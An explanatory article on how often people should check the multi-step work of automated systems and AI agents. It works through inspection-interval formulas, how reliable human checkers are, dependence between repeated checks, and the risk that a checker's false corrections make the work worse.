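# How often people should check automated multi-step work, and whether checking catches errors

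## What a human checkpoint is and what it has to achieve

A human checkpoint is a planned point at which automated work pauses, or someone samples it, so that a person can inspect the work and step in. Checkpoints are part of what engineers call supervisory control, in which a machine does the work and a person monitors it and intervenes when needed. Pilots supervise autopilots this way, and office workers now supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task on a computer through a long series of actions. How often a person should check the work depends a good deal on whether they find the errors when they do.

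*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) gives an AI agent the job of turning a set of scanned invoices into a spreadsheet and emailing it to the reimbursement office. Suppose there are ten invoices, and each step consists of reading one and entering its supplier, date and amount in a row. With a check after every step, the agent stops ten times and the person compares each new row with its scan. With checks at chosen points, the person might look after the first row to see that the columns are right, again after the fifth, and once more before the email goes out. With an end review, the person sees only the finished spreadsheet. The checking interval is the number of steps or the time between checkpoints. Here it ranges from one row with a check after every step to all ten with an end review.

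Zhou and colleagues tried nine agent systems and found that most ran the whole sequence alone, leaving people to review the work at the end. Those that paused did so because they could not continue without a password or payment card. Seven of the eight people in the team's preliminary study disliked reviewing only at the end, but they did not want to check every step either. One said of checking each step, "I'd rather do it myself."

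In continuous monitoring, unlike any of these, the person watches the work as it happens and decides when to interrupt, with no planned stops. One of the agents in the study allowed this by letting users take control of the screen at any moment, but six of the eight participants said this left them unsure when to check. To catch a fault in real time, they had to keep watching, which largely defeats the purpose of handing the job over.

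An approval prompt, such as "Send this email?", is a request that a person allow one action before the machine carries it out, whereas a checkpoint concerns work already done. People want approval prompts most when an action is hard to undo. The blind computer users in *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software, asked for confirmation before an agent deleted content, modified files or changed settings. A prompt can double as a checkpoint if the person inspects the work already done, such as a spreadsheet, before answering, but the prompt doesn't force them to do so.

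### How faults accumulate

A fault here means a wrong step or result in the automated work, whether or not anyone has noticed it. If each step is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps are correct with probability *p*ⁿ. For ten steps, that is about 35% if each step is 90% reliable (0.9¹⁰) and about 90% if each is 99% reliable. Zhou and colleagues describe agent tasks as often running to 30 steps, and at that length even 99% reliability per step means that every step is correct in only 74% of runs.

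Their own model does the same multiplication but lets each step have a different success rate. It also assumes that after one wrong step, every later step counts as wrong until somebody repairs the fault. If every step has the same success rate *p*, the chance that the first fault falls at step *m* is *p*ᵐ⁻¹(1 − *p*). In a ten-step run with a 90% success rate per step, the first fault, when there is one, falls on average between the fourth and fifth steps. If people review the work only at the end, the agent therefore continues for an average of more than five steps after the first fault.

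The invoices fit this only partly. A wrong amount in row three doesn't affect row four, though it does make the total wrong. At 90% accuracy per row, ten rows contain one wrong row on average, so most of the spreadsheets would need a repair, but usually a small one.

Independence is the shakier assumption. Suppose that in one job out of ten the agent swaps day and month throughout, and that it makes no other mistakes. Each row is still right 90% of the time, but now nine spreadsheets in ten are faultless, and a look at the first row or two will usually expose the tenth. Real agents seem to fall somewhere between these two cases. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a reference page from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, covers repeated runs of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, on software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model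 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the failure therefore depended on the task and would have recurred on a second run. This makes checking somewhat easier, because a repeated fault gives the checker more than one chance to see it. It also means that *p*ⁿ is a starting point for thinking about long jobs but a poor forecast of any particular one.

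### What has to go right at a check

A check helps with a fault only if the fault is visible at that point and the person looks where it is and notices it. The person must then trace the fault to the step that caused it and fix it without adding a new one, before the damage is done.

In the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, the most common agent error was a mismatch between the agent's log and its actions. For example, one log recorded a click on July 4th as the start date of a trip, while the screenshot showed July 9th selected. Someone reading only the log could not have noticed the error. In two hotel bookings, participants did not flag the agent's choice of a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport nearby, which the researchers had counted as an error. The researchers acknowledge that this choice was not objectively wrong, and researchers can't count missed errors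 without a clear standard for what an error is.

In three trials with Overcooked, a cooking video game that the agent played, participants saw that the result was off and went back through the history but did not find the first error. The agent had kept acting after its mistake, and they had expected it to correct itself. In two trials with documents, participants unexpectedly downloaded the file and fixed it by hand because the errors were minor. Fixing the file this way doesn't prevent the agent from making the same mistake in the next one.

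All 40 trials reached the stage of confirming the result, 35 went on to a search for the error, and 33 to a correction. A trial without an error would also have stopped at the first stage, so these figures are not success rates for checking.

Finally, the check has to happen before the error takes effect. If the email has already gone to the reimbursement office, a reviewer at the end can find the wrong amount but cannot stop the claim.

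A check works only if all six links hold, so their probabilities multiply, much as those of the steps do. In a hypothetical case where each link holds 90% of the time, given that the ones before it held, the whole check works about 53% of the time. Checking more often should make it easier to find the source of an error, because there are fewer steps to search, and should also help with timing. It doesn't help with faults that the screen doesn't show.

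Noticing a fault and correcting it are separate outcomes, and people often confuse them with two others, time saved and the feeling of control. Time saved can rise or fall regardless of the number of faults. A participant who complained about end review thought that more frequent confirmation would help "my confidence in the agent". That may well be right, but confidence can grow at a checkpoint where the person catches nothing.

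### Counting catches and mistakes

Suppose a person checks 100 spreadsheet rows, of which 10 are wrong. The figures are made up.

| | Row is wrong | Row is right | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person flags it | 7 (caught) | 9 (false alarms) | 16 |
| Person passes it | 3 (missed) | 81 (rightly passed) | 84 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of faults present at the check that the person notices, here 7 out of 10, or 70%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct rows that the person flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. Even with this lower rate, 9 of the 16 flags are false, because correct rows far outnumber faults.

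A false alarm does no lasting harm if the person looks again and leaves the row alone. It becomes a false correction when the person changes a right result into a wrong one. If that happens with 4 of the 9 false alarms, and the person properly repairs 6 of the 7 caught rows but botches the seventh, the sheet is left with 3 missed faults, 1 botched repair and 4 new faults. That makes 8 wrong rows, down from 10, even though the checker caught 70% of the faults. If the agent then improves until only 2 rows in 100 are wrong, and the checker's habits stay the same, false corrections alone add more than four wrong rows, and the sheet ends up with about five instead of two. Any study that reports only what checkers caught omits the errors they introduced.

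Three terms describe ways the catch rate falls. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants, and so missing faults. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to detect fewer rare signals the longer one watches for them. Habituation is paying less attention to a prompt or warning after seeing it many times.

Complacency is the hardest of the three to define. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find that most definitions share three parts: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard requires, and failures follow. They also report the objection that inferring complacency only from a missed error is circular, and the proposal to compare the person's rate of monitoring with an optimal rate instead. That seems better, since someone who rarely checks a machine that rarely fails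 may be behaving sensibly. But it requires knowing the optimal rate, which depends on how much time and effort checking takes and how much harm results from finding an error late.

### Von Neumann, Wiener and the length of tasks now

The problem dates back to the design of the stored-program computer. In *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, von Neumann (1945) described a machine that would carry out its instructions to the end without further human help, provided it worked faultlessly. But any device can malfunction, and he noted that it may be impossible to keep the probability of this negligible when a complicated device runs a long sequence of operations. "Any error may vitiate the entire output of the device", he wrote, and recognising and correcting such errors will generally require a human.

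Von Neumann's partial remedy was for the machine to detect its most frequent malfunctions, signal that one had occurred and where, and then stop. Under some conditions it might correct the fault and continue. This is a checkpoint that the machine triggers, and the fault has already been detected and located when the person arrives. It covers only malfunctions that someone foresaw, so people still have to catch the unusual ones. In the same pages he observed that most of the machine's intermediate numbers would stay inside it and never reach a record that a person could read. Someone who reviewed the work only at the end would therefore have had little to examine.

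In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued that people can lose control of a machine because they react too slowly. By the time a driver reacts, the car may already have hit the wall. When a machine works faster than we do, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". A person who can stop a machine also needs the information that tells them to stop it. Wiener compared lacking that information to locomotor ataxia, in which patients have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense where their limbs are.

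One of the article's examples has little to do with speed, though. A bottle factory set to maximum output ruins its owner with unsaleable stock, because the owner learns six months late that production should have stopped. The bottles pile up slowly enough for anyone to see, so the owner either checks too rarely or looks at the wrong thing. For actions that are both fast and irrevocable, Wiener thought the only safeguard was to be quite sure beforehand of the purpose put into the machine, which amounts to moving the check to the start.

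The interval between human checks has become more pressing because AI agents are taking on longer jobs. METR tracks this with a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5 it was around 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, when METR added a newer model to its reference page, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis and found that the doubling time changed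 by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs alone. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent is five times as fast, a person who checks it once an hour has five hours' worth of human work to inspect each time. At the horizon, by definition, half the attempts fail. In METR's tests, a program scores the attempts and finds the failures, but in an office, whoever opens the file often has to find them, perhaps many hours' worth of work after the first mistake.

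### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models can give the most efficient checking interval for a given fault rate, time per check and amount of effort to redo work. They cannot show whether people catch faults, because the catch rate is an assumption. In Zhou and colleagues' model, for example, a person who inspects a state always judges it correctly.

Measuring real catch rates requires laboratory experiments, in which researchers plant the faults and so know how many the participants missed. The researchers also control the interval between checks, so they can tell whether changing it made the difference. But the sessions are short, the participants often have no stake in the work, and faults usually occur more often than in a well-run plant. Experiments with AI agents have the same strengths and much the same limits, but their tasks are closer to current use. Usage records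 cover large amounts of real work and show how often people approve, interrupt or take over, but seldom whether they were right to.

Observing double checks in hospitals and other workplaces shows whether people follow the rules for a check, which experimenters tend to assume. The fault counts are less reliable, since a fault that both checkers missed may never be discovered. Accident reports have the opposite bias, because investigators look only at cases where every check failed. A good report can show which step failed, and sometimes why, in more detail than any experiment, but not how often the same check had worked before.

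## How often to check: the cost of looking against the cost of a late discovery

Every check takes time, and so does repairing the steps an agent has built on an unnoticed error. Checking more often adds checking time but reduces repair time. A short calculation gives the checking frequency that balances the two.

### The square-root rule

Suppose a check costs *c* and a person makes one every *T* steps. Checking then costs *c*/*T* per step. Let *r* be the chance that a step introduces a fault, and *w* the loss for each step the agent runs on top of it. A fault is as likely to arise early in an interval as late, so on average it sits in the work for about *T*/2 steps before the next check and costs *w* · *T*/2. With faults arising at rate *r*, the total cost per step is about

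*c*/*T* + *r* · *w* · *T*/2.

The first term falls as *T* grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*c* / (*r* · *w*)).

If a check takes 60 seconds, one step in a hundred goes wrong, and each step built on an error takes 30 seconds to redo, the best interval between checks is √(120/0.3) = √400 = 20 steps.

| Steps between checks | Checking, seconds per step | Late discovery, seconds per step | Total |
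| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 0.15 | 60.15 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.75 | 12.75 |
| 10 | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 15 | 15.6 |

Checking every step costs ten times as much as checking every twentieth, but near the optimum the exact interval matters little. Checking twice or half as often as one should adds only 25% to the total cost. A rough guess at the fault rate *r* is good enough, because the best interval depends on the square root of *r*, so misjudging *r* by a factor of four puts the interval off by only a factor of two.

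The rate *r* should count only faults that later steps build on. For a wrong amount in a single invoice row, *w* is close to zero, and the person might as well find it at the end. But if the agent has put dates in the supplier column, every row it adds after that will need retyping.

The derivation also assumes that faults are rare and checks are perfect. The first assumption is easier to defend. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Nakagawa's textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, gives exact equations for a constant fault rate. With the numbers above, the best interval under these equations is 19.4 steps for minimizing the total cost up to the discovery of a fault, and 21.5 steps for minimizing the cost per unit of time.

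As agents improve, more of the checks made under this rule will be of work with nothing wrong in it. If the fault rate falls a hundredfold, from one step in 100 to one in 10,000, the best interval grows only tenfold, from 20 steps to 200. The share of checks that turn up a fault then drops from about one in five to about one in fifty.

### What belongs in the cost of a check

Each check takes a fixed amount of time to break off other work, open the file and remember what the job was, plus reading time that grows with the number of rows. Someone who will read every row anyway spends the same total time reading whatever the interval, so only the fixed time belongs in the formula. If switching takes 15 of the 60 seconds and reading takes the other 45, the best interval is √(30/0.3) = 10 steps, half the earlier answer. With no fixed time, the best policy is to check after every step. Zhao, Guo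 and colleagues (2026) derive this result for automatic checks in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*.

In their model, when a check fails, the agent discards all work since the last successful check and runs it again. A fault then wastes about *T* steps instead of *T*/2, and the best interval shrinks to roughly √(*c* / (*r* · *w*)), or 14 steps with the original numbers. This model fits a person who can tell that a result is wrong but not where it went wrong, like the Overcooked players who searched the history without success.

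Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps in which it got about 5% of the steps wrong. They set the cost of a check at 1, 4 or 16 times that of one model call, and forecast that checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively would have the lowest total cost of the intervals they tried. The measurements matched all three forecasts, even though the formula assumes a constant fault rate and errors were much more likely at some points in the chains than at others. But the checker was a program that never missed a fault, so the experiment didn't test the main difficulty with human checkers, which is that they miss faults.

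Mistakes by the person checking also add to *c*. If one check in twenty leads to a false correction that takes ten minutes to fix, each check takes another 30 seconds on average, and the best interval rises from 20 steps to about 24.

### A checker who misses faults

Now let the person catch a fault with probability *d* at each check. Assume for the moment that missing it once makes a second miss no more likely, although dependence between checks is common. Catching the fault takes 1/*d* checks on average. The first comes after about *T*/2 steps and each further one after another *T*, so the average delay is

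*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2).

This replaces *T*/2 in the cost formula, and the best interval becomes √(*c* / (*r* · *w* · (1/*d* − 1/2))).

| Catch rate per check | Best interval, steps | Average delay, steps | Cost per step, seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 80% | 16.3 | 12.2 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 11.5 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| 20% | 6.7 | 30 | 18 |

A poor but steady checker should therefore look more often, though the gain is limited. In this example, someone who catches half the faults and checks every 20 steps loses 12 seconds per step. Moving to the best interval would save 1.6 of those seconds, while raising the catch rate to 80% and still checking every 20 steps would save 4.5, nearly three times as much.

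The advice to check more often also depends on *d* staying the same when checks become more frequent. Suppose that halving the interval from 20 steps to 10 makes the person hurry, and their catch rate drops from 50% to 25%. The average delay rises from 30 steps to 35, even though they make twice as many checks. A smaller drop can also cancel the benefit. Going from 20 steps to 11.5 is worthwhile only if the catch rate stays above about 41%. Experiments can measure how much frequent checking lowers people's catch rates.

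The formula leaves out one advantage of frequent checks because it assumes that work continues until somebody notices the fault. In practice, a job can end with faults still undetected. If a reviewer catches half the faults present at each check, a single review at the end of a 30-step job misses the other half. With checks after steps 10, 20 and 30, a fault from the first ten steps has three chances of being caught, one from the next ten has two, and one from the last ten has one. If misses are independent, about 29% of faults go undetected.

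### When the risk is uneven

Engineers worked out most of this theory in the 1960s and 1970s for equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as standby generators and stored missiles. For a constant failure rate, their answer is the square-root rule. *Inspection Policies* points out that this rule has the same form as the classical formula for how much stock a shop should order at a time, with the cost of a check replacing the cost of placing an order and the cost of delay replacing the cost of holding stock.

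Old equipment fails more often than new, however. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan (1963), in *Optimum Checking Procedures*, let the risk vary with age and looked for the best times *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on. Write *F*(*t*) for the probability that the machine has failed by time *t*, and *f*(*t*) for the rate at which that probability is growing. Moving check *k* slightly later makes every failure since the previous check wait a little longer. On the other hand, the check now catches failures that would otherwise have gone unnoticed until check *k* + 1, and saves the cost of that extra check. At the best schedule the loss and the gain cancel, so that

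*T*ₖ₊₁ − *T*ₖ = [*F*(*T*ₖ) − *F*(*T*ₖ₋₁)] / *f*(*T*ₖ) − *c*/*w*.

Each interval depends on the one before, so the time of the first check determines the rest. The engineer guesses that time and computes the later intervals. If any interval is longer than its predecessor, the guessed time was too late; if any is negative, it was too early. Nakagawa works through an example of a machine whose failure rate rises in proportion to its age. The best first check comes at 206 units of time, the next three follow after gaps of 102, 85 and 75, and by the fourteenth check the gap is down to 47.

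These calculations were laborious by hand. Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, simplified them by treating checks as frequent enough to form a continuous density, *n*(*t*) checks per unit of time. If the loss is proportional to the delay, the best density is √(*w* · *h*(*t*) / (2*c*)), where *h*(*t*) is the failure rate at time *t* of a machine that is still working. For Nakagawa's ageing machine, this puts the first check at 178 instead of 206, but by the fourteenth check the two schedules differ by less than 1%. Keller also gave a schedule that minimizes the worst possible cost when the probability of failure is unknown.

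Keller's formula applies easily to agents. If one part of a job is four times as fault-prone as the rest, checks there should be twice as frequent. Unlike an ageing machine's risk, an agent's may well fall over time, since errors such as misreading the instructions or swapping day and month tend to happen at the start. In that case, checks should be frequent early on and less frequent later.

Two other papers relax assumptions that matter for people. *On the Optimum Location of Checking Stations* (1963) covers items that travel a route of fixed length, close to an agent's finite chain of steps, with stations where someone finds and repairs defects. The loss can grow with distance in any way, so the method also covers faults that become harder to fix as more work depends on them. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* (Parmigiani, 1996) gives an exact solution for inspections that take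 time and can miss a failure, without requiring evenly spaced checks or a constant failure rate.

### How people space their own looks

These schedules are for an inspector who follows a timetable, but in continuous monitoring people choose when to look. Senders (1964), in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller of Multidegree of Freedom*, argued that they are still sampling, because the eyes can rest on only one place at a time. In communication theory, an observer needs 2*W* looks per second to follow a signal that fluctuates at up to *W* cycles per second, so a dial that fluctuates faster should get more looks. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, reported experiments that strongly supported their simple theory of how often and how long people look at each instrument.

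They also suggested, but did not test, that the time until the next look depends on the last reading. Someone who sees a pressure gauge close to its limit will presumably check it again sooner. Because several instruments can need attention at once, they proposed treating them as customers in a queue. A person with several agents faces the same problem. The 30-step tasks that Zhou and colleagues describe take 10 to 30 minutes, so 20 steps take about 7 to 20 minutes. If five agents each need a one-minute check every ten minutes, the person spends about half their time checking, and some agents will have to wait.

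Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, asked in 1970 how long a supervisor should wait between looks at a process that drifts rather than breaks. At each look, the supervisor resets the controls using the best information available, and those settings then become outdated. Sheridan's method is to calculate in advance how much a look would improve the settings on average, then choose the interval with the greatest benefit. By this measure, a look has value only if it might change what the supervisor does, so a reviewer who will click "continue" whatever the screen shows gains nothing by looking more often.

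Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, compared people's decisions with the best strategy in a tracking task. Participants tracked a randomly fluctuating signal, deciding when to take a fresh reading and where to set a control in the meantime. Their score combined a penalty for each reading with the squared gap between signal and control. They departed from the best strategy in several consistent ways. In particular, they tended to avoid long intervals between readings, even when these would have scored better.

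So people can check too often as well as too rarely. In the invoice example this would be a small mistake, since checking every 10 steps instead of every 20 raises the cost by only a quarter. But the laboratory task is very different from reviewing an agent's work. Its signal never stopped moving, so participants learned something new from each reading. Most checks of a reliable agent find no errors, and a person who has done thirty such checks in a row may behave quite differently.

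### Steps that nobody can undo

The square-root rule treats each step of delay in discovering an error as adding the same amount of harm. But once an email has gone out, a check one step later is hardly better than a check twenty steps later. Checking more often helps only if a check happens to fall just before the agent sends the email.

*Task-State Governance* (2026), a proposal for agents that operate ordinary software, distinguishes reversible actions, such as clearing a draft, from "compensatable" ones, such as sending a mistaken notification that a cancellation message can follow, and from irreversible ones, such as completing a payment. The average rule works well for drafts, but a payment needs its own calculation. Let *q* be the chance that the payment is wrong and *L* the loss if it goes through. A check beforehand saves *d* · *q* · *L* on average, so it is worth making whenever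 that exceeds *c*. If the last check was ten steps ago and faults occur once per hundred steps, the chance that something has gone wrong since is nearly 10%. If the person catches 80% of faults, a one-minute check is then worth making when a wrong payment would take more than about 13 minutes to sort out, as most would.

Checking more often throughout the job is a poor substitute for checking just before an action such as sending an email. A hospital's standby generator has to work the moment the mains fail, and one aim in *Inspection Policies* is to keep the probability that it is already broken at that moment below a set limit. In the invoice job, the chance of an unnoticed fault at a random moment is about *r* · *T*/2, or 10% with a perfect check every 20 steps. Reducing it to 1% takes a check every two steps, or ten minutes of checking in a 20-step job. The hospital has to rely on frequent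 checks because power cuts come without warning. An agent can announce that it is about to send an email, and one careful minute of checking then does more good than ten minutes spread across the job.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, also want people to focus their attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse. A checkpoint after a payment, they write, "records consent too late." Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that they reviewed, 40 clearly showed how the agent gets access to its tools, but only 6 clearly showed where the checkpoints fall and only 2 how to recover from a mistake. These counts describe what developers and researchers publish, and the systems themselves may have controls that nobody has described.

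Stopping only before irreversible steps can require few stops. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 agent tools on a five-level scale of reversibility and applied the ratings to recorded runs. In 29 runs, they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. Their rule required approval before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that only separates reading from writing. Their rule added nine approval points across 1,209 harmless runs. Deciding which steps are irreversible is harder. When an AI-assisted reviewer went over part of the list, only 75 of the 148 ratings it approved matched the originals.

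The same action can also be reversible on one computer and permanent on another. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files and databases, recovery depended on whether anything had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) analyses computers that save their state at intervals but can corrupt data without any signal. If the computer keeps only its most recent copies and the error is older than all of them, there is no clean copy to restore. The paper concludes that it is often better to save less frequently than efficiency alone would suggest, and raises the possibility of keeping some older copies. Someone who catches half the faults at each check and keeps the copies from the last three checks will discover one fault in eight only after the last clean copy is gone.

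## Why a second or tenth check may add little, or do harm

If misses are independent, *n* checks with a catch rate of *d* together catch

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

of the faults. Someone who catches 70% per check misses 30% of faults with one check, 9% with two and 2.7% with three. With ten checks, only about six faults in a million get through. Nobody should expect that from reading the same spreadsheet ten times, because whatever hid a fault from the reader the first time is usually still there the second time.

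### Putting numbers on dependence

Nuclear safety analysts ran into this problem when they estimated how often an operator makes an error and a colleague then misses it. Multiplying the two probabilities gave implausibly small answers. To address this, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) defines five levels of dependence between tasks, as part of THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), a method the industry still uses. Each level has an equation that uses *k*, the chance of failing a task taken by itself, to calculate the chance of failing that task after failing the one before. The table applies these equations to a checker with a 30% miss rate.

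| Dependence | Chance of missing again | With *k* = 30% | Three checks all miss | Ten checks all miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | *k* | 30% | 2.7% | 0.0006% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 33.5% | 3.4% | 0.002% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 40% | 4.8% | 0.008% |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 65% | 12.7% | 0.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 30% | 30% |

With high dependence between checks, a second check finds 10.5% of the faults, half of what it would find if the checks were independent, and a tenth finds 0.3%. With complete dependence, every check after the first finds nothing new. Moderate dependence reduces the benefit of repeated checks much less, since three checks still catch 95% of faults.

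Swain and Guttmann illustrate levels of dependence with a tax return. Someone who adds up a column of figures twice from top to bottom will probably repeat any mistake, so Swain and Guttmann assign high dependence. Adding from the bottom up the second time reduces the dependence to low, but not to zero, because a handwritten 3 that looks like an 8 will look like one from either direction. After a day's wait, the person has forgotten the sums, and the second addition is practically independent of the first. But someone who misread an ambiguous instruction will probably misread it again the next day. If the person gives a tax firm a believable but wrong record of expenses, the firm can't find the error however often it goes over the return. A reviewer who reads only an agent's log is in the same position when the log is wrong.

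The equations for low, moderate and high dependence put the chance of a repeated failure 5%, about 14% and 50% of the way from *k* to certainty. Swain and Guttmann chose these percentages without data, because they gave believable answers, and called them interim values. They had considered 25%, 50% and 75%, but found that even low dependence, at 25%, changed the results too much. For two tasks that each fail once in a hundred times, it raised the chance of failing both from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 400. There is no level between 50% and 100%, and Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, criticise the levels more generally for not covering the range of dependence consistently.

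More than forty years later, Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out to replace these assumptions with measurements. They first wrote the five equations as one:

chance of failing again = *a* + (1 − *a*) · *k*,

where *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 100%. Anyone who knows how often people fail a second action after failing the first can solve this for *a*. Their data came from student operators raising the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%. For the eight pairs of actions they list as examples, *a* ranged from 20% to 100%, so no single level fits them all.

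Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, in which one or two students failed both actions, and one of the two estimates of 100% comes from a single student. All eight examples include at least one double failure, whereas a pair without any would have scored zero. Yang and Park also set *k* at 0.1%, a standard figure from another method, although students failed the first action in these pairs in 6% to 33% of trials. For example, if the real chance of failing the second action was 10%, the lowest estimate of dependence would fall from 20% to 11%, so some of the apparent dependence may only reflect how hard the students found the steps.

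Subject to those cautions, dependence in a regression was 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the screen, 40 points lower when they were different types of task, and 22 points lower when the errors were of different types. It was 28 points higher when the actions called for different mental activities. Yang and Park suggest this may be because diagnosing a problem and then acting on it form one continuous task. Being on the same page of the written procedure made no clear difference. These results concern successive actions by one operator, so they are only indirect evidence about checking. If the same is true of checks, a reviewer who opens the finished spreadsheet should catch more errors than one who rereads the panel where the agent reported its progress.

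The equations also assume that each failure depends only on the one immediately before it, a simplification that Swain and Guttmann admit is not entirely valid. Over ten checks, the predicted share of missed faults therefore keeps shrinking towards zero unless dependence is complete. In an appendix to their work, R. G. Easterling proposed instead averaging over the conditions that the tasks have in common. Suppose that one fault in five doesn't show in anything the checker reads, and that the checker catches 87.5% of the others. A single check misses 30%, as before. A second check brings this down to 21.3% and a third to 20.2%, but the share never falls below 20%, however many checks are added. This seems closer to how people review computer work, where checkers catch the easy faults first and the ones that remain are increasingly those they can't see.

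### A second checker

Reliability analysts often assume that each extra checker adds less than the one before. SPAR-H, a simplified method that borrows THERP's five levels of dependence, assigns a second checker at least moderate dependence and a third at least high (Whaley and Kelly, 2012, *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*). If each checker would miss 30% of faults alone, and the first is independent of the person who did the work, the three together miss 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.65, or 7.8%, at these minimum levels. That is nearly three times the 2.7% that three independent checkers would miss.

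Whaley and Kelly think analysts apply the rule too widely. They would reserve it for someone who checks the work while standing beside the operator, and whose relationship with the operator matters. Two people who know and trust each other and don't have to fill in a form are likely to miss the same things. Even then, an analyst may assume less dependence if there is a good reason to.

One explanation for why one error makes another more likely is that a wrong idea of the situation persists from one action to the next. An operator who understands what is happening but presses the wrong button is no more likely than usual to get the next step wrong. An operator who has misdiagnosed the problem will keep making errors until something changes their mind. New information can do this if it is too strong to explain away. A long gap or a new crew may not, because a whole organisation can share a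 wrong belief.

Whaley and Kelly describe a shut-down reactor where a relief valve opened and stayed open. About 2,000 gallons of coolant drained before the operators isolated the leak, at most 17 minutes after it began. Analysts wanted to know how likely core damage would have been if the operators had failed to recognise the leak. Once the coolant had dropped far enough, vapour bubbles would have begun to disrupt the flow through the pumps, and alarms would have sounded. Whaley and Kelly therefore treat the operators' second chance to recognise the leak as independent of the first, even though the same people would have been in the same room.

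A later check can also work better than an earlier one because the evidence has built up. Swain and Guttmann describe a technician who sets up test equipment wrongly and then uses it to calibrate three instruments. When the first instrument seems to need a small adjustment, the technician makes it. Swain and Guttmann estimate a 90% chance that the technician becomes suspicious when the second one needs adjusting too, and finds the real error. They assume that anyone who isn't suspicious by then will adjust the third as well, so nearly all the benefit comes from the second check and none from the third.

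More recent guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), starts from such details. The analyst works out how the first failure changes the conditions for the next action. The two actions might share a location, procedure or staff, or the first failure might leave less time for the second action. For each change that matters, the analyst then raises the probability that the second action fails. Applying this to a second reviewer would mean asking what that person will see that the first did not, and how much time they will have.

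Two reviewers who look for different faults can catch more than two who work independently. Suppose each catches half the faults, one by checking only amounts and the other by checking only dates. If all the faults are in amounts or dates, the pair could catch every one, compared with 75% for independent reviewers. Swain and Guttmann leave this kind of negative dependence out of their equations because they consider it rare in a cooperative workplace, but a manager can create it by dividing the work this way. Studies of double checks in hospitals, cockpits and software inspection show how well real pairs do.

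### When corrections make the work worse

False corrections can make a check do more harm than good. Let *q* be the probability that a result is right before the check, *s* the share of caught faults that the checker repairs properly, and *f* the false-correction rate, as a share of right results. The check makes the work more accurate only if

(1 − *q*) · *d* · *s* > *q* · *f*.

The left side is the share of all results that the checker corrects, and the right side is the share it spoils. The break-even points below assume a catch rate of 50% and a repair rate of 90%.

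| Results right before the check | Faults repaired per 1,000 results | False-correction rate that cancels the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 45 | 5% |
| 98% | 9 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 4.5 | 0.45% |
| 99.9% | 0.45 | 0.045% |

When the agent gets 98% of its results right, a checker who spoils one right result in a hundred does slightly more harm than good. At 99.9%, the checker must spoil fewer than one right result in two thousand to do more good than harm. For the spreadsheet checker described earlier, the good and harm are equal at about 7 faults in 100 rows.

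The inequality gives every wrong result equal weight, which is often unreasonable. If an uncaught fault does ten times as much damage as a false correction, the checker can make ten times as many false corrections before the check stops being worthwhile. That assumption would be fair if the agent's usual mistake is to approve an invalid expense claim and the checker's is to reject a valid one, because the claimant will soon complain about the rejection.

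Repeating the check runs into a limit. Each round leaves fewer faults to repair but exposes nearly all the right results to another chance of being spoiled. If all the rates stay the same from round to round, the share of wrong results settles at

*f* / (*f* + *d* · *s*),

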